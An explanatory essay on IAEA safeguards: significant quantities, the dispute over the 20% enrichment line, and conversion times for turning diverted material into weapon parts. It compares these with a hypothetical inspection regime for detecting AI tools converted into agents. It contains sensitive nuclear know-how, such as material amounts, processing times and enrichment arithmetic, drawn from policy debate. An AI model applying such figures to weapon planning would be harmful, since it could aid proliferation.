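# IAEA timely-detection goals and conversion times for nuclear material, and whether AI verification could match them

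## What nuclear safeguards try to detect, and the AI question compared with them

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. They exist because civilian and military nuclear work share many materials and machines. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs, and used reactor fuel contains plutonium. States without nuclear weapons may lawfully own these materials and machines if they accept inspection. But a state could turn a lawful stock of material into a weapon in a limited time, so detection is most useful while other governments can still respond.

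Regulators would face a similar problem if they permitted some artificial intelligence (AI) systems and banned others. A rule might allow AI tools, which answer a question or perform a bounded task on request, but ban AI agents, which plan and act over many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The owner of a lawful tool could convert it into a banned agent, and an inspector would have to find out in time to respond. The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants since 1962 and has published estimates of how much nuclear material a state might need for a bomb and how quickly it could convert that material for use in one. Those estimates provide a standard for judging an AI inspectorate.

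### The treaty bargain

Governments wanted early warning before they had any inspectors. *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (IAEA, 1983) traces the term "safeguards" to 1945 and to the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, an American scheme for the international control of atomic energy. The plan's drafters wanted a system that would give "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" of a nation's steps towards atomic warfare. They also wanted the most sensitive plants to be operated internationally, but a system of inspection developed instead. In the early 1950s exporting countries began to require checks on the nuclear equipment and material they sold. Until then, international agreements had rested chiefly on good faith. IAEA inspectors later took over this work and made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

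According to the booklet, governments singled out nuclear material for safeguards mainly because nuclear weapons are so destructive. Another reason was that inspectors can detect most nuclear materials easily and measure them accurately, which they cannot do with conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. In the early years, the materials were also scarce and expensive, and only a few countries had them, so they were fairly easy to track.

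The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made inspection part of an exchange. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (Article III). In return, Article IV confirms every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in the trade in equipment, materials and knowledge. All parties, including the five, also agree to negotiate towards disarmament (Article VI). Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, in *IAEA Safeguards*, counted 176 non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, as of August 2020.

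The treaty allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire much of the capability needed to make a weapon. Under inspection, the state may enrich uranium and separate plutonium from used fuel. It may also use nuclear fuel in a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA and undertakes to keep the material out of explosives. Much therefore depends on whether inspectors notice the remaining steps toward a weapon.

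### The objective in paragraph 28

The NPT obliges states to accept safeguards but does not specify how inspectors should work. The IAEA's governing board gave that job to a committee, which in 1970 and 1971 negotiated INFCIRC/153, a template for the agreements that states would sign. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful use, whether for nuclear weapons, for other nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". The objective also includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

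The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines diversion under these agreements as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or for purposes unknown. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to find a weapons workshop or prove what a government intends. They only have to detect that material has left its declared use and nobody can explain where it went.

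The negotiators reached this wording in stages. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, trace its history using a 1984 study written for the US government. An early version of paragraph 28 was narrower and concerned the measurement of material unaccounted for, the difference between the amount in a plant's books and the amount its operator measures. The committee preferred "detection of diversion" because inspectors could also pursue it by other means, such as seals and cameras. Bytchkov and Carlson regard the result as a compromise that lacks technical precision. They also point to a second statement of purpose in paragraph 2, under which the IAEA must ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Paragraph 28 refers to time and quantity, which paragraph 2 does not, but it does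 not squarely address material that a state has never declared. Hibbs and colleagues describe how, until 1991, the agency concentrated in practice on the material and plants that states had declared.

The legal wording rests on the assumption that a state that breaks its agreement will leave signs of this in its plants or records, and that inspectors should be able to find them. Bytchkov and Carlson call this the verification hypothesis. If inspectors look properly and find no such signs, the agency may conclude that the state has complied. That conclusion is only as reliable as the methods behind it, since inspectors can't distinguish a violation that leaves no detectable sign from compliance.

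In its glossary, the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect. The agency has no power to stop a state by force. Its inspectors report, its board judges whether a state has broken its agreement, and governments decide what to do. In another booklet, the IAEA compares itself to an international auditor whose work also serves as a warning system, and adds that the warning would matter in very few cases, if any. On that view, most inspections produce reassurance, which is valuable in itself because distrust between neighbours can motivate a state to build a bomb.

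### Where the numbers came from

INFCIRC/153 does not define "timely" or "significant", and inspectors cannot plan a year's visits without more specific terms. "Timely" could mean before the first weapon is finished, or early enough for diplomacy to prevent the weapon, which is much harder to achieve. "Significant" needed a separate amount for each kind of material, since losing a kilogram of plutonium is far more serious than losing a kilogram of natural uranium.

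The task of supplying numbers fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. The account of its work here comes from Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. SAGSI spent several years on the problem and picked out four quantities that the objective needed, whether or not the text mentioned them:

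- the significant quantity, or how much material matters;
- the detection time, or how long a diversion may go unnoticed;
- the detection probability, or how likely inspectors are to notice a diversion that has happened;
- the false alarm probability, or how likely they are to report one that has not.

The false-alarm rate matters because an inspectorate that accused every state would detect every diversion, but people would soon ignore its accusations.

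In 1977, SAGSI sent its estimates to the agency's Director of Safeguards as provisional guidelines, not requirements, for planning inspections and evaluating how well safeguards worked. According to Cochran, the agency accepted them on those terms. Cochran is a critic who thinks several of the numbers are too lenient, and his paper is a conference draft. But his account is consistent with the IAEA's statement, in the foreword to the glossary that now contains the estimates, that the glossary has no legal status.

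The American government had put forward its own figures, which show how rough such estimates could be. A document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a State Department cable, sent without the commission's clearance shortly before talks in Europe, that proposed amounts of material that safeguards must detect and ranges for the detection and false alarm probabilities. Nobody had done a formal study to produce the figures or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another, and the executive branch regarded them only as desirable goals. SAGSI took years to develop its own separate figures, but officials treated those as aims too.

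In practice, however, the numbers became the objective. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, the agency restated the objective in paragraph 28 as detecting, in time, the diversion of one significant quantity from any single facility or other declared location. "In time" came to mean within the conversion time, the period a state would need to turn the diverted material into weapon parts.

### Kinds of nuclear material

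The length of that period depends on the material the state starts with. Uranium from a mine consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic masses. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235, the one that neutrons of any speed can split. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, and the word is also used for the share itself. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as low enriched if it contains less than 20% uranium-235, and as high enriched if it contains 20% or more.

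Reactors provide a second route. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Thorium turns into uranium-233 in the same way. The used fuel at first contains the new material mixed with fission products, the highly radioactive remains of split atoms. Material in this state is called irradiated, and separating the nuclear material from the fission products is called reprocessing.

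The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories according to how much of this work remains.

| Category | Examples | What a state would still have to do before making weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Separated plutonium, high enriched uranium, uranium-233, and their compounds and mixtures | Convert it to metal, if it is not metal already |
| Irradiated direct-use material | Plutonium in used reactor fuel | Separate it from the fission products, then convert it to metal |
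| Indirect-use material | Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | Enrich it, or irradiate it in a reactor and separate the product, then convert it to metal |

Used fuel is dangerous to handle, but it counts as direct-use material because the plutonium in it needs no further enrichment or change into another element. The only plutonium the agency leaves out of this class is material that is at least 80% plutonium-238. Depleted uranium, in the last row, has less than the natural share of uranium-235 and is usually left over from enrichment.

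### AI tools, AI agents and the step between them

AI also has permitted materials. A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly using a large body of data. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models.

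Suppose someone uses such a model to draft emails. She pastes in a message, asks for a reply and gets one, and the model does nothing more until she asks again. Used this way, the model is a tool. Then she installs a small program with access to her inbox, calendar and bank card, and tells it to arrange a family trip to Lisbon in May for under 2,000 euros. The program sends the goal and the latest messages to the model, requests a next step, carries it out, saves the result in a file of notes and calls the model again. Over several days it writes to hotels, compares their answers, moves a dentist's appointment and pays a deposit, without further instructions from her. The program and the model together form an agent, though the model is the same file as before. A program like this, which calls a model repeatedly, keeps its notes and connects it to other programs, is called a scaffold.

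Owners can also change the model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on examples of completed long tasks can make a model work better as an agent. Tool-to-agent conversion covers both methods, which an owner may combine.

AI differs from nuclear material in ways that weaken the comparison. A laboratory can measure whether a uranium sample is enriched above or below 20%, but there is no agreed measurement that separates an AI tool from an agent. A travel assistant that stops for approval before every payment, for example, falls somewhere in between. Plutonium diverted to a weapon is missing from the store it came from, whereas copying a weights file leaves the original in place. The IAEA also makes its agreements with governments, which declare their material and open their plants to inspection.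 Many AI models run on private hardware, meaning computers that belong to individuals or firms and are outside any registered or inspected data centre, such as a gaming computer in a bedroom or a server in a dentist's office.

No treaty today forbids converting AI tools into agents, and firms sell agents openly, so the comparison concerns a proposed kind of rule. People also dispute whether agency is the right thing to forbid, since a regulator could instead limit a system's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, or particular harmful uses.

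Such a rule would soon need its own version of paragraph 28. Diversion would mean converting a permitted tool into an agent. The drafters would have to decide whether an unexplained change was enough for an alarm, as "purposes unknown" makes it in the nuclear case, or whether inspectors had to show that an agent was operating. A significant quantity might be a number of chips, running copies or something else inspectors could count. The drafters could not define "timely" until somebody estimated how long the conversion takes, and the email example suggests it could take an afternoon for a simple agent.

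## Significant quantities: how much material the inspectors look for

The IAEA turns the word "significant" into a separate weight for each kind of nuclear material, which it calls a significant quantity, or SQ. Its 2022 glossary defines an SQ as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The current values are:

| Material | One significant quantity |
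|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Inspectors count the whole element for plutonium and thorium, but only the uranium-235 for enriched uranium, so the total weight of one SQ of enriched uranium depends on the enrichment. It takes 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%, to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

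The SQ determines what a year's inspection of a plant has to rule out. Under the standard criteria that the agency drew up between 1988 and 1995, inspectors must do enough work to conclude that, during an accounting period, nobody diverted one SQ or more and nobody secretly used the plant to produce or separate direct-use material.

### What the figure does and does not mean

An SQ is larger than the amount of nuclear material that would end up in the finished weapon because it includes an allowance for material lost in making the weapon parts. According to the glossary, it should not be confused with a critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction.

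Some states could make a bomb with less than one SQ. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, quote older IAEA texts that relate the values to a first nuclear explosive made by a state that has none, and trace the direct-use figures to a 1967 United Nations document. A footnote says that the nuclear-weapon states could use much less material with highly sophisticated techniques, but treats those techniques as special cases.

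People often ignore these qualifications and divide a stock of material by the SQ to get a number of bombs. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) collects examples in which even that calculation was done wrong. In one, a White House blog post said that 400 kg of highly enriched uranium removed from more than ten countries was enough for 16 bombs. Sixteen is 400 divided by 25, but the 25 kg refers to uranium-235, and much of the removed uranium was far from pure uranium-235. If its average enrichment was 36%, the paper's illustrative figure, it would have contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs.

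In their other example, *The Economist* paraphrased an Israeli intelligence chief as saying that Iran's 100 kg of 20% uranium would be enough for up to four weapons once enriched to 90%. The stock held 20 kg of uranium-235, less than one SQ. The magazine did not give his assumptions, and he may have assumed that a bomb needs much less uranium than the IAEA assumes. Dalnoki-Veress and his co-authors accept that a capable state could build a bomb with less, and they defend the SQ mainly as an agreed reference point. They say they have seen no description of the device the advisory experts had in mind when they recommended 25 kg.

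### The campaign for lower values

After German authorities seized nuclear material believed to come from Russia, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) asked the IAEA in August 1994 to cut its direct-use values about eightfold. Cochran and Paine worked at the NRDC, an American environmental group. American regulations already used lower figures than the IAEA's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required its strictest security at any site holding the amounts in the last column below.

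| Material | IAEA significant quantity | NRDC proposal | US threshold for strictest security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-235 in high enriched uranium | 25 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |

American regulators use their threshold to decide which stores need the heaviest protection against thieves, who might steal from several places. Inspectors use the SQ as the amount a government must not be able to remove unnoticed. The low American threshold therefore does not prove that the SQ is too high, but it does show that American regulators took smaller amounts seriously.

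Cochran and Paine argued that the IAEA's figure for plutonium reflected the technology of 1945. The Nagasaki bomb reportedly contained 6.1 kg, and by 1951 American laboratories had tested weapons containing far less. Much of the knowledge had since become public, so in their view the agency could no longer treat small weapons as a special case. Safeguards also apply to states with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany.

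They also raised two objections that depend less on weapon physics. A state could recover a good part of the material included in the SQ as processing losses. It could also combine small amounts taken from several plants, which is a reason to set each plant's threshold well below the amount needed for one bomb.

Little of the opposition in the press coverage that Cochran and Paine reprinted with their proposal concerned the physics. The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the IAEA had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, and those states preferred the existing values partly because of the expense. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought that could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses. An executive at the American arm of British Nuclear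 Fuels told the *New York Times* that the proposal's hidden aim was to shut down the reprocessing industry. She added that no diversion had ever taken place at a safeguarded site.

Weapon specialists disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium value. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted it reduced to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapon design at the Los Alamos laboratory, accepted that experts could build weapons with less material but doubted that terrorists could, and he called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His objection applies less to safeguards than to rules on theft, because safeguards are meant to detect diversion by governments, which can employ experts.

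The US Energy Department, which makes the country's nuclear weapons, had by then lowered its public estimate of the plutonium needed for a small weapon to 4 kg. Moore (2025) reports in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the department still uses 4 kg while the IAEA uses 8 kg, and attributes the gap to different assumptions about the adversary.

Bruno Pellaud, the head of the agency's safeguards department, formally answered the NRDC in September 1994. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. But he wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and each time had found too little reason to change them when it considered "mass, isotopics, availability of weapons technology and the costs of safeguards implementation" together. He also objected to treating the SQ as a sharp threshold, because inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any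 amount, and that chance rises gradually with the amount.

Pellaud was right that a diversion of 7 kg can be detected, but the agency plans its work to rule out the loss of one SQ and sets no comparable goal for half of one. He also included cost, which is sensible to consider when deciding how to use a limited number of inspectors but has no effect on how much plutonium a bomb needs. The SQ is therefore partly an estimate about weapons and partly a decision about how much checking member states will pay for. Pellaud added that the agency was studying changes to the values as part of a wider reform, but the 2022 glossary still gives the figures that the NRDC attacked.

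An AI regulator who set a threshold in chips would also have to choose what level of skill to assume, since an expert might run an agent on fewer chips than a beginner would need.

### Whether a smaller quantity would mean more inspections

The IAEA uses the SQ to set how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect, and bases how often they inspect mainly on the conversion time. Moore says that cutting the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, but this conflates the two. If plutonium requires a monthly check, it would still require one after the SQ is halved.

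A smaller SQ would mostly change how much inspectors must do on each visit. The IAEA glossary calls this the intensity of an activity, as distinct from its frequency. Suppose a store has 100 sealed cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and the operator secretly empties enough of them to obtain one SQ. Inspectors measure cans chosen at random and want at least an even chance of picking an empty one.

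With an SQ of 8 kg, four cans are empty and the inspectors need to measure 16. With an SQ of 4 kg, only two are empty, and if the inspectors measure *n* cans, the chance that they miss both is

(100 − *n*)(99 − *n*) / (100 × 99).

This falls below one half when *n* reaches 30. Halving the SQ therefore nearly doubles the measuring on each visit, while the number of visits stays the same. Kyd's estimate suggests that Moore's warning about cost could still be roughly right.

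In some cases, though, a smaller SQ would make checks more frequent. One such case follows from Cochran and Paine's simplified example of a plant that makes plutonium fuel. About 15 kg of plutonium builds up in the equipment each year, and the operator can measure it only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. After a little more than five years it passes 8 kg, and the IAEA would become seriously concerned. With an SQ of 4 kg, the IAEA would become concerned after less than three years, so the plant would have to shut down and clean out its equipment about twice as often, as Moore says. With the NRDC's 1 kg, the IAEA would become concerned within the first year.

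Cochran and Paine also expected small stores to need more frequent inspections under a lower SQ, since a state could combine material from several of them to reach the new amount. Cochran wrote in 2005 that a substantial cut in the SQ could also significantly change the estimated conversion times. A state that needs less material may need less time to process it, and shorter conversion times would justify more frequent inspections.

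### The step at 20%

The SQ for uranium-235 rises from 25 kg to 75 kg when enrichment falls below 20%. Cochran gave the example of a state with 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, treated as just below the threshold. This uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one SQ of indirect-use material. The state then enriches all of it to 93.5%.

Enrichment splits the original uranium, called the feed, into an enriched product and a depleted remainder called the tails. No uranium disappears, so the weights of product and tails add up to the weight of the feed, and the same is true of the uranium-235 alone. From these two conditions it follows that

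P/F = (x_f − x_t) / (x_p − x_t),

where F is the weight of the feed and P the weight of the product, and x_f, x_p and x_t are the shares of uranium-235 in feed, product and tails. If the tails contain 0.3%, the right-hand side is (0.20 − 0.003)/(0.935 − 0.003), or 0.211. Multiplied by 375 kg, that gives 79 kg of product. The product contains 74 kg of uranium-235, which is almost exactly three SQs of direct-use material.

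So a state that diverted one SQ of this uranium could end up with three. The count could change even without enrichment. By the glossary's table, 375 kg at 19.9% is slightly less than one SQ, while a nearly identical 375 kg batch at 20% is three.

Losses during enrichment could justify some difference between the two values. Ten tonnes of natural uranium, which is also one SQ, contains about 70 kg of uranium-235. Two-fifths of that stays in the tails, so the same formula gives only 43 kg of product at 93.5%, or about 1.6 direct-use SQs. With feed at 20%, less than 1 kg of the 75 kg stays in the tails. A single figure for all uranium below 20% is therefore most lenient just under 20%, where the uranium is closest to weapon grade.

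The IAEA has a measure without this step, the "effective kilogram", which Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues recommend. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The 375 kg comes to 15 effective kilograms at 20% and 14.9 at 19.9%. But because this measure reflects how useful uranium is at its present enrichment, it would understate the danger from a state with an enrichment plant. After enrichment to 93.5%, the same stock would come to 69 effective kilograms.

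### The dispute over uranium just below 20%

For decades the step at 20% mattered little in practice, because few reactors used fuel close to it. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to 3–5%. Many newer designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 10–20% uranium-235, and most designers prefer 19.75%. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, puts the amounts these projects require at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. Ten tonnes at 19.75% currently counts as 26 SQs, but would count as 79 if the agency treated it as high enriched uranium.

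Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that HALEU is usable in weapons without further enrichment. They put the practical limit at about 12% uranium-235 and estimated that a weapon made from 19.75% material would need several hundred to about 1,000 kg. They based this on a formula from the wartime bomb project. Its exact constants come from classified tests, so they approximated the inputs from open sources.

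At 19.75% enrichment, one SQ weighs 380 kg, which is within their estimated range. If they are right, 75 kg of uranium-235 is not far too large a quantity for a state that uses HALEU without enriching it further. The bigger mistake would be labeling HALEU "indirect-use", which assumes that the state must enrich the uranium first. Inspectors allow much more time to detect the diversion of material with that label.

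Kemp and colleagues also looked into the history of the 20% line. After studies at Los Alamos in 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was unusable in weapons in any quantity. It judged that uranium between 10% and 20% could be used if there was enough of it, so it allowed exports up to 20% only in amounts too small for a weapon. Its later security rules for American users exempted all uranium below 20%, regardless of quantity. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that the exemption looked harmless because research reactors held only small amounts. Carson Mark, who later opposed the NRDC's lower plutonium figures, told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10%.

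They recommended a new review by weapon-laboratory experts, with independent scrutiny. Based on current information, they favoured either limiting power-reactor fuel to an enrichment below 10 to 12% or protecting large amounts of HALEU as strictly as weapons-usable material. They warned that without restrictions, countries holding the fuel would be "only days away from a bomb".

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, called that phrase inflammatory and unsupported. It argued in an open letter that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also said that Kemp and colleagues had neglected existing safeguards and the difficulty of making a working explosive from HALEU, which might be impossible with some advanced fuels. It objected to the United States changing the limit alone, since other countries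 had helped to set it through the IAEA.

The point about particular fuels is strong, because a limit based on enrichment alone ignores the form of the material. The safety record is less persuasive, because it comes mainly from research reactors, and Kemp and colleagues had already argued that one such reactor holds too little HALEU for a weapon. To make a weapon within the "days" they warn of, a state would also need to have its workshops ready and the rest of the weapon built, which the article does not show for any country.

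Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the case unconvincing. They wanted governments to choose the limit by weighing proliferation risk against the reactors' benefits, and they considered the cost of a lower limit "real and meaningful". Kemp and colleagues, by contrast, had expected only modest economic consequences for many designs.

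Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025, Lyman returned to the origin of the numbers in *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel*. The cable is the State Department message that the NRC had not cleared, and its criteria covered uranium of high and low fissile content. Lyman cited the newly released papers in calling for an urgent international review of small reactors that need HALEU. The hasty drafting is a good reason to re-examine the 20% line, but it doesn't show whether a weapon made from HALEU would work.

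Most of the evidence that could settle this question is secret. *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025) is a reply to the *Science* article from the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. Hruby wrote that her agency had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU in largely classified reports, and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She named reactor type and the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form as the factors that matter, which is a broader test than a single enrichment percentage.

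Meanwhile, the US Energy Department has awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build HALEU capacity, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how the agency's non-proliferation office dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium into HALEU for industry and helps reactor companies include safeguards in their designs. Kemp and colleagues had cited the Energy Department's financial role as a conflict of interest, so they wanted independent experts with security clearances to check any official review.

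## Conversion times: how long diverted material takes to become weapon parts

How soon inspectors need to find missing material depends mainly on its conversion time, which the IAEA defines as the time a state would need to turn the material into "the metallic components of a nuclear explosive device". The IAEA estimates this time separately for each of four groups of material.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Work that fills the time |
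|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | Shaping the metal |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides; unirradiated mixtures, such as fresh mixed-oxide fuel; scrap | 1–3 weeks | Chemical reduction to metal, then shaping |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Reprocessing, then reduction and shaping |
| Uranium below 20%; thorium | 3–12 months | Enrichment, or irradiation in a reactor and reprocessing; then reduction and shaping |

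The times come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, which gives them as orders of magnitude, such as "order of weeks", with the range in brackets. The stages in the last column follow from the glossary's definitions of the materials. Mixed-oxide fuel is reactor fuel made from plutonium and uranium oxides, and it is called fresh until it goes into a reactor.

Every route ends with shaping, and all but the first include chemical reduction, which turns a compound into metal. The IAEA does not break its ranges down by stage, but subtracting one range from another gives a rough allowance of at most eleven days for reduction, three to ten weeks for reprocessing, and nearly all of the three to twelve months for enrichment. The IAEA adds only that no single factor determines the range of one to three weeks, and that pure compounds tend towards the lower end and mixtures and scrap towards the higher.

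### What the estimates assume and leave out

In these estimates, the IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs to convert the material and manufacture the parts. It also assumes that the state has rehearsed the work, for example by making dummy parts from a substitute material, and has built, assembled and tested all the weapon's non-nuclear parts. The estimates exclude the time needed to move the material from the store to the workshop, assemble the weapon and complete any later steps.

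Suppose a state removes 8 kg of plutonium, as oxide, from a store on 1 March. By the IAEA's estimate, the state could finish making metal weapon parts between 8 and 22 March. If the journey to the workshop takes two days, those dates become 10 and 24 March. The state would then still have to assemble the weapon. If it has not built the workshop yet, it may need many more months.

The real time from diversion to weapon is therefore longer than the conversion time. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since every state has to move the material and assemble the weapon after the diversion. But a state can build its workshop, rehearse, and test the other parts years beforehand, and inspectors may not know, so the IAEA plans for a fully prepared state. It based its standard inspection criteria on the premise that a state's ability to convert diverted material "cannot be ruled out, regardless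 of State-specific factors".

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) listed the three assumptions about preparation under detection time, and the 2022 edition moved them into the definition of conversion time. In the 2001 edition, they applied only to states without an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and to states where the agency had not concluded that there was no undeclared material. The 2001 entry for conversion time had a different assumption, that the state was following a plan with a high chance of success and little risk of discovery before it had made at least one weapon. The four ranges are the same in both editions.

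Iran shows how far a real state can be from these assumptions. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, estimates of how long Iran would need for weaponization, the work of making a usable warhead, ranged from a few months to two years. According to Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapon programmes, the strikes damaged facilities at Esfahan that Iran had used or planned to use for making uranium metal, and killed several senior scientists. If Iran has no other metal plant, one to three weeks is too short an estimate for converting its high enriched uranium.

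Iran Watch also points out that a state could make the non-nuclear parts in a laboratory, where they would be hard to detect, while it enriched uranium elsewhere. The total time would then depend on the slower job. Enriching in a week would gain little for a state that still had two years of weaponization work to do, but if that work were already finished, enrichment would take up most of the remaining time.

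News reports about Iran usually give a different figure, the breakout time. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, defines it as the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, which he puts at about 27 kg. Breakout time covers enrichment but not turning the product into metal parts, so comparing it with the IAEA's estimate for uranium enriched to below 20% requires adding the one to three weeks the IAEA allows for that step.

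Anyone who estimates how long it takes to turn an AI tool into an agent will also have to assume something about what the owner has prepared. An owner who has already written a scaffold and tested it on another model will need much less time than one who has not started.

### The 1945 test for metal

Cochran checked the IAEA's shortest estimate, seven to ten days, against the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. The case fits the estimate's assumptions well, because the Americans had assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts before they had all the uranium. The enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent the uranium as metal to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in small batches over about a year.

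Cochran cites no record of how long Los Alamos took to shape the parts, so he worked it out from the deliveries. He estimated that Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained. Given some losses, it had probably not produced enough before that date. The metal took about two days to reach Los Alamos, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Cochran concluded that Los Alamos had made them in nine days or less.

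The nine-day limit depends heavily on the 3 kg. Cochran also reports that Oak Ridge produced about 22 kg in the six weeks from mid-June, roughly half a kilogram a day, so 3 kg was about six days' production. If Los Alamos lost almost no metal, it could have received the last of what it needed six days earlier, and the limit would be 15 days. The limit also covers only the last parts, since the laboratory had been receiving metal for months and could have shaped others earlier.

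However, the Hiroshima bomb used more than the IAEA's 25 kg significant quantity and had more uranium parts than the kind of weapon that quantity implies. Cochran thought a state today could make the smaller number of parts in seven to ten days. The 1945 evidence supports an estimate of one or two weeks but is too rough to show whether seven days is more accurate than 14.

### Compounds, mixtures and scrap

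For unirradiated compounds and mixtures, Cochran accepted the lower end of the IAEA's range, about a week, but called the upper end, three weeks, "unnecessarily generous". He argued that a small facility could turn several significant quantities of plutonium into metal in a few days. With another seven to ten days to shape the metal, the total is about two weeks at most.

Sokolski's (2025) slide presentation in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds* compares Cochran's estimates with the IAEA's. Sokolski directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American group that commissioned Cochran's estimates and wants tighter safeguards. His table lists Cochran's estimate for fresh mixed-oxide fuel as seven to ten days, the same as for metal. That leaves no time for reducing the oxide to metal, unless shaping the metal takes less time than the IAEA expects.

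The two sides' estimates are closer than they appear, because Cochran's example concerns pure plutonium compounds, which the IAEA also places near the lower end of its range. The three-week figure applies mainly to mixtures and impure scrap, and Cochran gives no separate evidence about how long those take to convert. An inspector who knows that a store holds pure plutonium oxide should plan for one to two weeks.

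### Used fuel and the plant to reprocess it

The one-to-three-month range for irradiated fuel depends on the assumption that the state already has a reprocessing plant. In the late 1970s, American officials worried about states that had power reactors but no such plant. GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) dealt with an August 1977 Oak Ridge National Laboratory memorandum containing a conceptual design for a simple plant that a state could build quickly. The auditors asked whether states without nuclear weapons could build and run such a plant, first with no time limit, then quickly, and then in secret.

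A later summary of the Oak Ridge study, quoted by Cochran, estimated that the plant could start operating four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. A study at Sandia Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, estimated that six technicians would need about eight months of preparation to produce the first kilograms.

If shaping takes another seven to ten days, the Oak Ridge figures imply that a state starting without a reprocessing plant would need four and a half to six and a half months. A state with the plant ready would need 14 to 17 days, about half the IAEA's minimum for irradiated fuel. So the IAEA's range is too short for an unprepared state and may be too long for a fully prepared one. Cochran nevertheless accepted that range for states without a declared reprocessing plant.

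The Oak Ridge figures describe a hypothetical plant, and new chemical plants often start slowly. But the wartime record also suggests that processing can be quick. According to Cochran, workers at Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium for the American bomb programme, extracted plutonium within a week of starting on a batch of fuel.

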